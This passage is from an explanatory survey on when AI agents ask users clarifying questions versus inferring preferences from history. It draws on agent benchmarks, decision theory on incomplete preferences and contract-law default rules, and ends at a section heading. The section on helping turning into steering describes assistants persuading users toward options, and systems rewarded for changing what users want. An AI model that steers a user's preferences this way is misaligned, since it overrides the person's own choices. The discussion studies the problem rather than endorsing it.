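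Dong and colleagues had language models estimate everything the formula needs, including the probability of each reply to a multiple-choice question. In one task, a version of the flight game, the model first saw five past choices. Their method matched or beat the best carefully tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty for asking was very high. In a guessing game with the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while a system that asked nothing scored 0. Within each test, every question carried the same penalty, however hard it was to answer.

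Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use a more detailed measure of the effort that questions demand. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, people's judgments of which took more effort matched this measure in 75% of cases, excluding ties.

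They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service tasks. Agents without a limit asked 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to between one and three questions cut the burden on the user by 36% to 73% and preserved 86% to 94% of the task reward. A rule adapted from Dong and colleagues slightly raised the burden and lowered the reward. The adapted rule estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, not how much the answer would improve the result.

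An answer can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an instruction and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work. For one set of tasks, the table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the information | What to produce | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
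| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The groups were small, so differences of a few points mean little, but an agent clearly needs to ask early when the goal is missing. When agents were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

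### Telling inferable details from ask-only ones

Before an agent can judge whether a question is worth asking, it has to notice which details are open and whether the user's history settles them. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agents received a log of one fictional user's 3,051 past events across 26 mock apps.

Each missing detail was either inferable from the log or ask-only, meaning that only Jordan could supply it. If Jordan says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations identify the restaurant but not the time or party size. The average task required about two inferable details, and 58.5% of tasks required at least one ask-only detail.

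Human reviewers checked every detail. When the log contained mixed evidence about an inferable detail, they edited the log until the evidence was clear. Where possible, they gave each ask-only detail a value that differed from the app's default, so that agents would rarely succeed by luck. A language model played Jordan, with instructions to answer only what the agent asked.

| Agent | Required actions completed | Tasks completed | Inferable details correct | Ask-only details correct | Ask-only details the agent asked about | Requests that were necessary |
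|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
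| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

An agent gets credit for a required action, such as making a reservation, even if the details are wrong, but it completes a task only if every action and detail is right. The best agent carried out over 90% of the required actions but completed fewer than half the tasks. All seven agents did worse on ask-only details than on inferable ones. They rarely asked Jordan anything, sending between 0.08 and 0.35 messages per task. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of ask-only details right but asked about only 15.9% of them, so some of its correct details were probably lucky guesses, although the two figures use different averages.

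Because the reviewers removed mixed evidence, the benchmark tests whether agents can tell clear cases apart. It doesn't show how well they would handle a belief held with 88% confidence. It also covers only one invented person, whose habits were easier to read than most people's.

### Four kinds of mistake

Ning and colleagues read every failed attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. At least 84% of each agent's failures included one of four mistakes about what the user wanted.

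| | The agent noticed the choice | The agent did not notice the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask-only detail** | Silent guess: it took "with friends" to mean at most four people and booked a car with one seat too few | Silent default: it left the app's pre-filled travel dates unchanged |
| **Inferable detail** | Wrong inference: it started recording a run, although the user had switched to morning bike rides | Missed inference: it booked a Japanese restaurant without the bar seating the user normally chose there |

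Weighing the benefit of an answer against the burden of asking could prevent a silent guess, because the agent knows that the detail is open. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning, then guessed. This comparison can't prevent a silent default, because an agent that accepts the pre-filled dates never considers asking about them. An agent could catch these defaults by listing every field in a form before submitting it and noting whether each value came from the instruction, the history, the user or the app.

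### When instructions, habits or options change

In 34 of the tasks, the usual choice was wrong or unavailable. In 11 of them, the instruction contradicted a habit, as when someone who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium one. In 10, recent events showed a new habit, such as choosing aisle seats after mostly choosing window seats. Agents got fewer details right on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, though they carried out the required actions about as well.

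In the other 13 tasks, where the preferred option was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent did better on ask-only details. Agents seem to ask more reliably about a sold-out item than about a detail nobody mentioned. Even so, one agent that couldn't find a ribeye steak ran ten different searches for it, although the user would have accepted a strip steak from another shop.

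### More history or more questions

Giving an agent more history helps it infer details but doesn't help it ask about the ones it can't infer. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The full log did not improve on that. The model's score on ask-only details barely changed. As the history grew, it asked fewer unnecessary questions, but the share of ask-only details it asked about also fell, from 33.6% to 21.2%.

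Ning and colleagues then made two agents look for missing details and ask about them before starting work.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose | Claude Sonnet 5, asking first | Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose | Qwen3.8-27B, asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details the agent asked about | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
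| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

For Claude, these percentages imply that unnecessary requests rose from about 20 to about 130 over the whole benchmark, or one per task. Claude sent roughly eight more messages for each additional task it completed. Someone who would rather answer eight short questions than have one botched booking should prefer the version that asks first, but that version would waste less of their time if it could identify which questions were necessary.

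### Choosing the question

A good question distinguishes between possibilities that lead to different actions. In the flight example, asking "Do you dislike changing planes?" doesn't help, because both kinds of traveller would say yes. Asking "Would you pay $80 more to fly direct?" would tell them apart, provided the traveller has an answer.

Zhang and colleagues rate a question highly only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. Asking a customer whether a particular replacement is acceptable meets these conditions, but asking them to confirm their only order doesn't. They also built an agent that checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. With the same limit on questions, this reduced the burden on the user by a further 13% with little loss of reward, whereas checking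 without the record made the questions worse.

Questions can also target what a person's demonstrations leave unclear. Merker and colleagues built a robot that names the neglected feature in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" before it requests more demonstrations.

This brought a small improvement in their user study, but only when the researchers gave the new demonstrations extra weight for the named feature. Without the extra weight, the learned reward got worse by 0.017 on a scale with a range of 1. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three ways of asking, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using information about what the person was trying to demonstrate.

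Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the volunteers' workload. Five of them preferred it, five preferred to watch the robot's own attempt first, and two preferred no guidance. Those who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask whether the feature matters. A booking assistant might ask, "You've always flown with the same airline. Do you mind which one I book?"

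### Asking without a history

An agent with no record of the user can still investigate before asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened 500 bug reports and gave the full versions to a simulated user. Two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked an average of about four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some that the code could have answered, and obtained only slightly more information. Claude Sonnet 4, when required to ask, fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full reports.

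By default, the models almost never asked questions. The researchers then mixed full and shortened reports and tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, this fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly on only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. When encouraged, Llama 3.1 asked questions on over 90% of reports, whether or not anything was missing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

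*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks for nine simulated apps. Some instructions omit a detail, some are impossible to carry out as stated, and some call for the user's approval before a particular step, which is a question of authority as well as preference. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6% of the tasks.

One experiment varied what GPT-5.5 could learn from the user, to test how much of the difficulty lay in asking. The model completed 41.8% of tasks when it had to ask, 78.1% when it had all the answers from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The first figure uses a slightly stricter standard, because it also requires the model to have asked every necessary question.

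Some agents asked a good question and received a useful answer, but then forgot an earlier requirement. Others asked several questions at once and matched the answers to the wrong questions. An assistant that asks about the price limit and the seat in one message can make the same mistake, which is a reason to ask about one thing at a time, even if that takes another message.

### Why agents ask too little

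In *iPrefBench*, a language model judged whether each message was clear and answerable, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. All seven agents scored at least 94%, so the wording of the questions is not the main problem.

An inability to find missing details also isn't the main reason agents fail to ask. Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 26% of ask-only details under the standard prompt and 85% when it had to look for them before starting. The standard prompt told agents to try to settle open details from what they knew about the user, and to ask only if a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently. That instruction may therefore explain some of the failure to ask, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because the second condition changed both the wording and when the agent considered asking.

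Training's role is still conjecture. Ning and colleagues found similar mistakes in Claude and Qwen, and suggest that agents optimised to work autonomously share this behaviour. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training puts too much weight on finishing the task. They point to Qwen 3 Coder, which sometimes asked where a fault was, got the answer and searched the code for it anyway. This is plausible because an agent trained only on complete instructions never gains anything by asking, but neither group varied the training. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, reward only one for asking necessary questions, and compare their behaviour on new tasks.

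An explanation based on autonomous training would also have to account for why models differ so much and why some ask too often. In the block-building game described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every omission, even when the speaker's habits made the answer predictable. The game's rules stated the point penalties for asking a question and for making a mistake, but users rarely give an assistant either figure.

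## When the person has no preference to infer

A traveller who regularly visits one client can fly in the morning or in the afternoon. The fares are the same, and the traveller has booked each flight five times. An assistant making the eleventh booking could explain this record in four ways, one of which is that the traveller doesn't mind which flight they take.

The traveller may like the two flights equally. They may be unable to rank them, because the morning flight gives them more time with the client and the afternoon flight lets them have breakfast with their children. They may be new to the route and have no view yet. Or they may strongly prefer the afternoon, but a colleague chose half of the departure times.

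| State | What it means | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The flights are equally good to the traveller | A small discount on either one settles the choice |
| Incomplete preference | Neither flight is better, but they aren't equally good | A small discount doesn't settle the choice |
| Preference not yet formed | The traveller hasn't worked out what matters to them | The choice becomes clear after examples or an explanation |
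| Preference never displayed | The traveller has a view that the bookings don't reflect | The traveller answers readily when asked |

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the airline takes $10 off the morning fare. The traveller prefers the discounted morning flight to the same flight at full price. If they had been indifferent between the morning and afternoon flights at the original fares, they would now prefer the discounted morning flight to the afternoon one. If they are still torn, they were not indifferent. Since they didn't prefer either original flight, their preference is incomplete.

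Standard utility theory excludes this case by assuming that people can compare any two options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without that assumption, which he found hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, describe such a person with a set U of utility functions instead of a single one:

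x ≽ y exactly when E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U

The function u gives each outcome a number, and E is the average over chance events. The person ranks x at least as high as y only if every function u in the set gives x an average at least as high as y's.

Let *a* be how many dollars more the morning flight is worth to the traveller than the afternoon flight. For an indifferent traveller, *a* is zero, so a $1 discount on the morning flight is enough to make it the better choice. For the torn traveller, *a* might range from −40 to 40. A $10 discount shifts that range to −30 to 50, which still includes both negative and positive values. The discount has to exceed $40 before all the functions rank the morning flight higher.

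The test assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that they carry over from one pair to the next. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects that someone who insists on completeness can reject transitivity instead, and say that the traveller is indifferent between M and A, and between A and M+, yet prefers M+ to M. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and argue that incompleteness need not be a problem for rational choice. Other philosophers think it may be vague which flight is better.

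The assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on any of these accounts it would be wrong to predict that $10 will decide the matter. It does need to make sure that the traveller noticed the discount, since their choice can't show how they respond to a discount they didn't notice.

### How choices can reveal indecision

Economists have commonly held that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete, meaning that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer can sometimes tell indifference from indecision by choices alone. A person who is indifferent between two options accepts both or rejects both whenever both are available. The observer can identify indecision when the person takes the first option over the second from one set, but accepts the second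 from another set that also contains the first.

For example, the traveller says that either M or A would be fine. Then M+, the same flight as M for $10 less, appears in the search results. The traveller drops M but would still accept either A or M+. The traveller prefers M+ to M but not to A, so they didn't value M and A equally.

The method needs a third option that the person can rank against one of the pair but not the other. Gerasimou (2021) points out in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* that choices can rule out indifference but not indecision, because someone who can't rank two options might still accept or reject them together every time.

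Letting people postpone a choice removes this problem if they choose only when one option is at least as good as all the others. If two options are equally good, people who would accept one would then also accept the other. If they can't compare two options, they choose neither while both are available.

Gerasimou tested both approaches on 273 people. Each saw 50 menus of two to four options and could choose more than one option from a menu. Each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total. About half the participants could also postpone a decision at a cost of 30p. For 56% of participants, simple models of stable preferences explained at least 40 of the 50 decisions. Models with complete preferences fitted best for 35% of all participants, and models with incomplete preferences fitted best for 21%. Of the 57 people in the incomplete group, 36 showed both indifference and indecision.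 Ties between models were counted as complete preferences, so the 21% may be too low.

People who could postpone were also more consistent when they did choose. About 13% of them were perfectly consistent, compared with 4% of those who had to choose every time. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had already found this effect in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) when people could pick only one option.

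A booking history usually contains one purchase per trip, so it looks as if the traveller had to choose every time. An assistant could learn more by also logging the searches the traveller abandoned.

### Preferences formed in the act of choosing

Sometimes a person has no ranking until someone asks for one. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two views of what surveys measure. On one view, people already have an answer to whatever the researcher asks. On the other, they hold a few basic values and work out everything else on the spot, so the wording of the question can affect the result. Paul Slovic, another psychologist, drew on experiments in which many people reversed their ranking of two bets, choosing a fairly safe bet over a riskier one with a bigger prize but putting a higher price on the riskier bet.

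In a study published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that a random procedure might hold them to it. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16. Across the products, students with above-median digits offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest.

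The students' answers were still orderly. Almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines, a pattern Ariely and colleagues called "coherent arbitrariness". An assistant that checked these answers for consistency would have found little wrong, although an irrelevant number had influenced how much the students offered. The size of this effect is less certain, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring for ordinary consumer goods in 2012.

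### What an inference method returns anyway

The Boltzmann-rational model can't represent a person who lacks a preference. Suppose the torn traveller books equally often at four price differences, with the morning flight $60 more expensive, $20 more expensive, $20 cheaper and $60 cheaper. They take the cheaper flight when the difference is $60, but when it is $20 they can't decide and take each flight half the time. The best-fitting Boltzmann model then has *a* = 0 and β ≈ 0.04, which describes someone who likes the flights equally and makes an ordinary number of mistakes. More such bookings would make the assistant more confident in this description, even though the traveller isn't indifferent.

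The result is worse if the traveller resolves their indecision by taking whichever flight is at the top of the page. With β fixed at 0.05, the model gives these estimates for the same person:

| Flight at the top of the page | Estimated extra value of the morning flight |
|---|---|
| Morning | $42 |
| Afternoon | −$42 |

The whole $84 difference comes from the booking site's layout. An assistant that plans with either estimate will treat that estimate as the traveller's own taste.

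Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that any procedure that turns incomplete preferences into a complete ranking must make a substantive choice about the incomparable cases. They write about measuring well-being, but the point also applies to a reward function, which gives every flight a number. An assistant could instead store a range, such as −40 to 40, and treat a decision as unsettled if it depends on where in the range the value lies.

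### Features that need an example or an explanation

Asking the person won't help if they can't answer yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. The shopper may come to care a lot about lug depth, but first has to learn what it is.

The COPREF model keeps a list of the features on which a simulated user has formed a preference. The list starts short and grows to include a feature when the agent does something suited to it. The names of the three types come from the economics of consumer information.

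| Type of feature | Example | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | A style the user recognises on sight | An example |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

Saracay and colleagues checked the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that was of the same type for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

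The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it shows that people had something to say after the help, but not that they would have given the same answer after seeing different sweaters. Most participants were young, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

COSHOP, the accompanying benchmark, tests whether agents give this kind of help. It has 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books). Each user's target is the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features they have formed a preference about. The pair succeeds if the user picks the target, so the agent has to find the right item and teach the user enough to recognise it.

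| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it received the user's full preferences at the start, compared with 27.6% when it had to rely on conversation, so searching was not its problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with COPREF users, so much of its difficulty came from features that users couldn't answer questions about.

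The agents mostly asked questions and showed items. The median number of explanations was zero for every model. GPT-5.2 asked about nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of them only confirmed what the user had already said. It ended 37% of conversations after two turns. When agents did show items, they often described only the features the user already knew about. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 36% to 46%.

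GPT-4.1 mini's average fell from 36% to 24% when it had access to the user's past ratings and purchases, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 19% to 13%. One would expect this if the missing preferences had never formed, though the histories may also have distracted these fairly weak models.

COSHOP's simulated users differ from real people in some ways. Saracay and colleagues assigned the types by comparing each customer's purchases with the catalogue, and they usually classed a rare value as credence, so all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can form a preference about a book's author. The software that identifies which features an agent has asked about was right only 74% of the time. In other ways the simulated users are easier to help than real ones, because they form a preference after a single example or explanation and never change their minds.

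### Preferences that a detail sets off

*ACCORD* (2026) tests a similar situation in shopping and travel booking. Its simulated users have some "triggered" preferences, which they reveal only when the agent mentions the relevant detail, not when it asks general questions. One shopper looking for running shoes has never heard of carbon-fibre plates but wants them after learning that a shoe has them.

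The table compares triggered preferences with ordinary unstated ones, which users reveal when asked. A score of 1 means the agent's final choice satisfied all preferences of that type.

| Model | Shopping, unstated | Shopping, triggered | Travel, unstated | Travel, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
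| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The shopping scores for triggered preferences are based on only about 35 cases, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the two kinds of preference is large for every model. Prompting the agents to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently improve the results.

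One traveller in the benchmark has a triggered preference to avoid three named airlines. A real person would probably have had that preference for years. The simulated user behaves the same whether a preference is new or already held but unspoken, so the benchmark measures whether agents bring up useful details, not whether they can tell the difference. In practice an agent may not need to, since mentioning the airline helps in both cases.

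### Choosing a response

If the traveller is indifferent, the assistant can book either flight. It should not count that booking as the traveller's free choice, just as it should not count flights it fills in automatically.

Picking arbitrarily is riskier when the preference is incomplete, because a series of acceptable choices can leave the person worse off. Suppose the assistant has booked M+, the discounted morning flight. The schedule changes, and the assistant switches to A, which the traveller doesn't rank below M+. Later it switches to M, which the traveller doesn't rank below A. The traveller now has the original flight at $10 more, although no single switch went against their preferences. The assistant can prevent this by remembering the options it has given up and never switching to one the traveller ranks below any of them.

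If the traveller has not formed a preference, the assistant can help by showing two contrasting itineraries or explaining what a fare condition means. This takes more of the traveller's time than a plain question, so it is worth doing only when more is at stake.

A reversible choice suits a traveller who can learn what they prefer only by trying it. Someone new to a route can book one return trip, flying out in the morning and back in the afternoon, whereas a ten-trip pass for morning flights would commit them before they knew which they preferred. Reversible options usually cost more, as fares with free cancellation do, so the assistant should compare the extra cost with the likely loss from a wrong booking.

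The assistant can also leave the choice to the traveller, which is the natural response when two things the traveller cares about conflict. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that a good assistant then helps the person understand the options and remains agnostic about which is best. The experiments on postponement suggest also offering "decide later" where the fare allows it, because people who have to choose at once choose less consistently.

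### When helping becomes steering

An assistant that helps someone form a preference can also influence which preference they form. Suppose a direct flight costs $75 more than one with a stop, and avoiding the stop is worth $20 to the traveller. Suppose also that a vivid account of missed connections would raise that value to $100. Whether the assistant should give the account depends on which valuation counts, the one the traveller holds before hearing it or the one they hold after.

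| Standard | Persuade, then book direct | Say nothing, then book the one-stop flight |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's view beforehand | $55 worse off | No change |
| The traveller's view afterwards | $25 better off | No change |

An assistant that tries to satisfy the traveller's later view has a reason to persuade them. An assistant that sticks to the earlier view has no such reason, but it also has no reason to mention that this connection fails one day in four, which the traveller would surely want to know. Requiring an option to be acceptable under both views rules out the direct flight, whatever the facts are. If the traveller had no earlier view, the first row of the table has no numbers.

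In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing what its users want. They also compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, and found that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

One reply is that the assistant can influence people even when it stays silent. The order of the search results already affected what the torn traveller booked, and someone had to choose that order. This is a good reason not to treat silence as neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is fair.

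Another reply is to aim for what the person would want if they were better informed. The assistant could then report the connection's failure rate but could not exaggerate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when someone has learned a fact. But it doesn't work when their values have changed, for example because they have taken up a new way of life, since neither their old view nor their new one is better informed. An assistant can also steer the person by choosing which accurate facts to mention.

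Designers can also try to remove the system's incentive to steer its user. A system that earns more reward under some instructions than others has a reason to talk the user into the easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the AI system itself incomplete preferences, so that it works hard at whatever task it has but doesn't rank one schedule of tasks above another. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

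COSHOP can't detect steering, because each simulated user has a predetermined answer for every feature and can only discover it. Training an agent on such users would reward it for raising new topics and never penalise it for swaying the answer. To test for steering with real users, an assistant could show half of them a direct flight first and the other half a one-stop flight first. If the order predicts what they say they want, the assistant is shaping their views more than helping them form their own.

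### Whether preferences are the right target

These difficulties lead Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for a general-purpose assistant. They say a preference is only an ordering of options, without the reasons behind it. The traveller who books the afternoon flight to have breakfast with their children would want something else when the children are away, and the ordering alone can't show that. They add that using a single reward number means assuming people can always trade one value against another. Preferences also change over time, depend on the setting, and may reflect poor circumstances or a wish to harm someone, so they argue that a system needs a further standard for deciding which to serve.

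They propose that the system's role should set the standard. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty, respecting the person's values and not pretending to know the answer to a hard choice. They argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a language model's answers for helpfulness or truthfulness, they are judging how well the answers meet a standard rather than saying what they personally want. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, extends the argument to workplaces, where an AI system may have to follow a profession's ethical norms as well as individual wishes.

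Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the use of preferences, but they accept that learning a reward function can be appropriate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs, such as travel planning. Most travellers can say roughly what an hour of sleep is worth to them in dollars. Critics also object to reducing preferences to a single number, but a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference without forcing a ranking. The objection therefore applies to one way of representing preferences, not to preferences themselves.

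A defender of relying on preferences can add that someone has to decide what a good assistant does, and that people will disagree about it. If developers decide, their preferences replace the user's. Even a badly formed preference is at least a check on a system built to override what the user wants for the user's own good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by saying that everyone with a stake should agree on the standards, and that an assistant would still need to learn each user's preferences to help them.

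For flights, the two positions imply much the same behaviour. They differ on choices such as whether to change career or move abroad, where people often can't rank the options and the choice itself may change their preferences. An assistant that inferred a preference from past choices in such a case would be deciding something the person had not yet decided.

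## Fallback rules in contract law, medicine and AI laboratories' specifications

When a traveller's history doesn't settle a choice, the assistant needs a rule for where to look next. Judges and doctors have used such rules for much longer than engineers have. A judge may have to decide what two merchants owe each other when their contract omits a term, and a doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient who left no instructions. Both consult possible sources of an answer in a set order. AI laboratories have begun to write similar rankings into the documents that guide their models.

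### Conduct and custom in contract law

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that American states have adopted, with some variations, to govern sales of goods and other business dealings. Its section 1-303 covers three kinds of conduct that can help a court decide what an agreement means. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, has these definitions:

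- A course of performance is what the parties have done under the contract in dispute. It exists only if the contract calls for repeated performance, and if one party accepted what the other was doing while knowing about it and having a chance to object.
- A course of dealing is the parties' conduct in earlier transactions with each other, provided that a court can fairly treat it as a shared basis for understanding what they say and do now.
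- A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or line of business that people can expect it to apply. Anyone who relies on one has to prove that it exists and warn the other side in advance.

The court first tries to read the written terms and all the conduct as consistent with each other. If it cannot reasonably do so, express terms take priority, followed by course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade.

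Suppose a grocer orders 100 pounds of peas a week from a farmer for ten weeks, and the contract doesn't mention packaging. Farmers in the area normally ship peas in 50-pound sacks, so with no other evidence the grocer should expect sacks. But this farmer has always sent the grocer 10-pound bags under earlier contracts, and that history prevails over local custom. If the farmer then delivers 25-pound boxes for the first three weeks, and the grocer sees them and doesn't object, their conduct under this contract prevails over their earlier practice.

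A written term requiring bags would normally prevail over all of this. But conduct under the current contract can also show that a party has given up a written right, so a grocer who accepts boxes for nine weeks may have trouble insisting on bags in the tenth.

The traveller's ten bookings resemble a course of dealing. Under the Code's order, they would rank below a correction the traveller made last week on the same trip and above what most travellers do. Because the order ranks sources instead of adding them together, no amount of history can override a clear written term. When an inferred reward was added to a written one, a low weight on the written reward meant that three old bookings overrode a $400 limit.

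The drawback of a ranked list is that it takes little account of the strength of the evidence. Three weeks of boxes can outrank years of bags, whereas a Bayesian calculation might attribute the boxes to a temporary shortage of bags. The Code compensates by setting conditions for what counts as evidence. A traveller who accepts a pre-filled flight without seeing any alternatives has had no real chance to object, so the acceptance would establish nothing under the Code's test, though many of the memory systems described earlier would store it as a preference.

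### What the law supplies when conduct is silent too

If neither the contract nor any conduct settles the matter, the Code provides default terms, and a court can fill in a reasonable price or a reasonable time for delivery. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner examined how lawmakers should choose such defaults in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989).

The conventional answer was a majoritarian default, the term that most parties would have written for themselves, because it reduces drafting costs. Suppose 100 pairs of traders need to settle who insures goods in transit. Seventy want the seller to do it, 30 want the buyer to, and replacing the default term costs each pair $5. Total drafting costs are $150 if the default makes the seller responsible and $350 if it makes the buyer responsible.

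Choosing the default that most people want works less well when people don't know what the default is, because those it doesn't suit keep the wrong term instead of replacing it. Suppose 70 pairs of contracting parties want one term and 30 want another, and the wrong term costs each of the 70 pairs $2 and each of the 30 pairs $20. A default that suits the majority then costs $600 in total, while one that suits the minority costs $140.

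Ayres and Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a term that the parties would not want, so that at least one party has a reason to speak up and replace it. They called this a penalty default. The Code's treatment of quantity is an example. A court will supply a missing price but generally not a missing quantity, so a sales contract with no quantity is usually unenforceable. Hardly anyone wants that result, so the rule pushes the parties to write down a quantity, which they can do far more easily than a court can reconstruct it later.

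A penalty default can also prompt one side to share information that only it has. In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that this rule encourages a miller who could lose a lot from a delay to tell the carrier so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

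With a booking assistant, which party is better informed depends on the question. The traveller knows more about their own tastes, so a default of "cheapest flight unless you say otherwise" might prompt them to mention that they hate changing planes, but only if they know about the default and remember it. The assistant knows more about the search results. If it knows that a connection fails one day in four, a rule that makes the booking company pay for any missed connection the traveller wasn't warned about would give the company a reason to have the assistant disclose the risk.

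People sometimes stay silent despite the penalty because raising an issue would reveal something that weakens their position. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this among the reasons contracts are incomplete. The miller, for example, might fear that the carrier would triple the price if it learned what the crankshaft was worth.

### Where the comparison between contracts and AI holds

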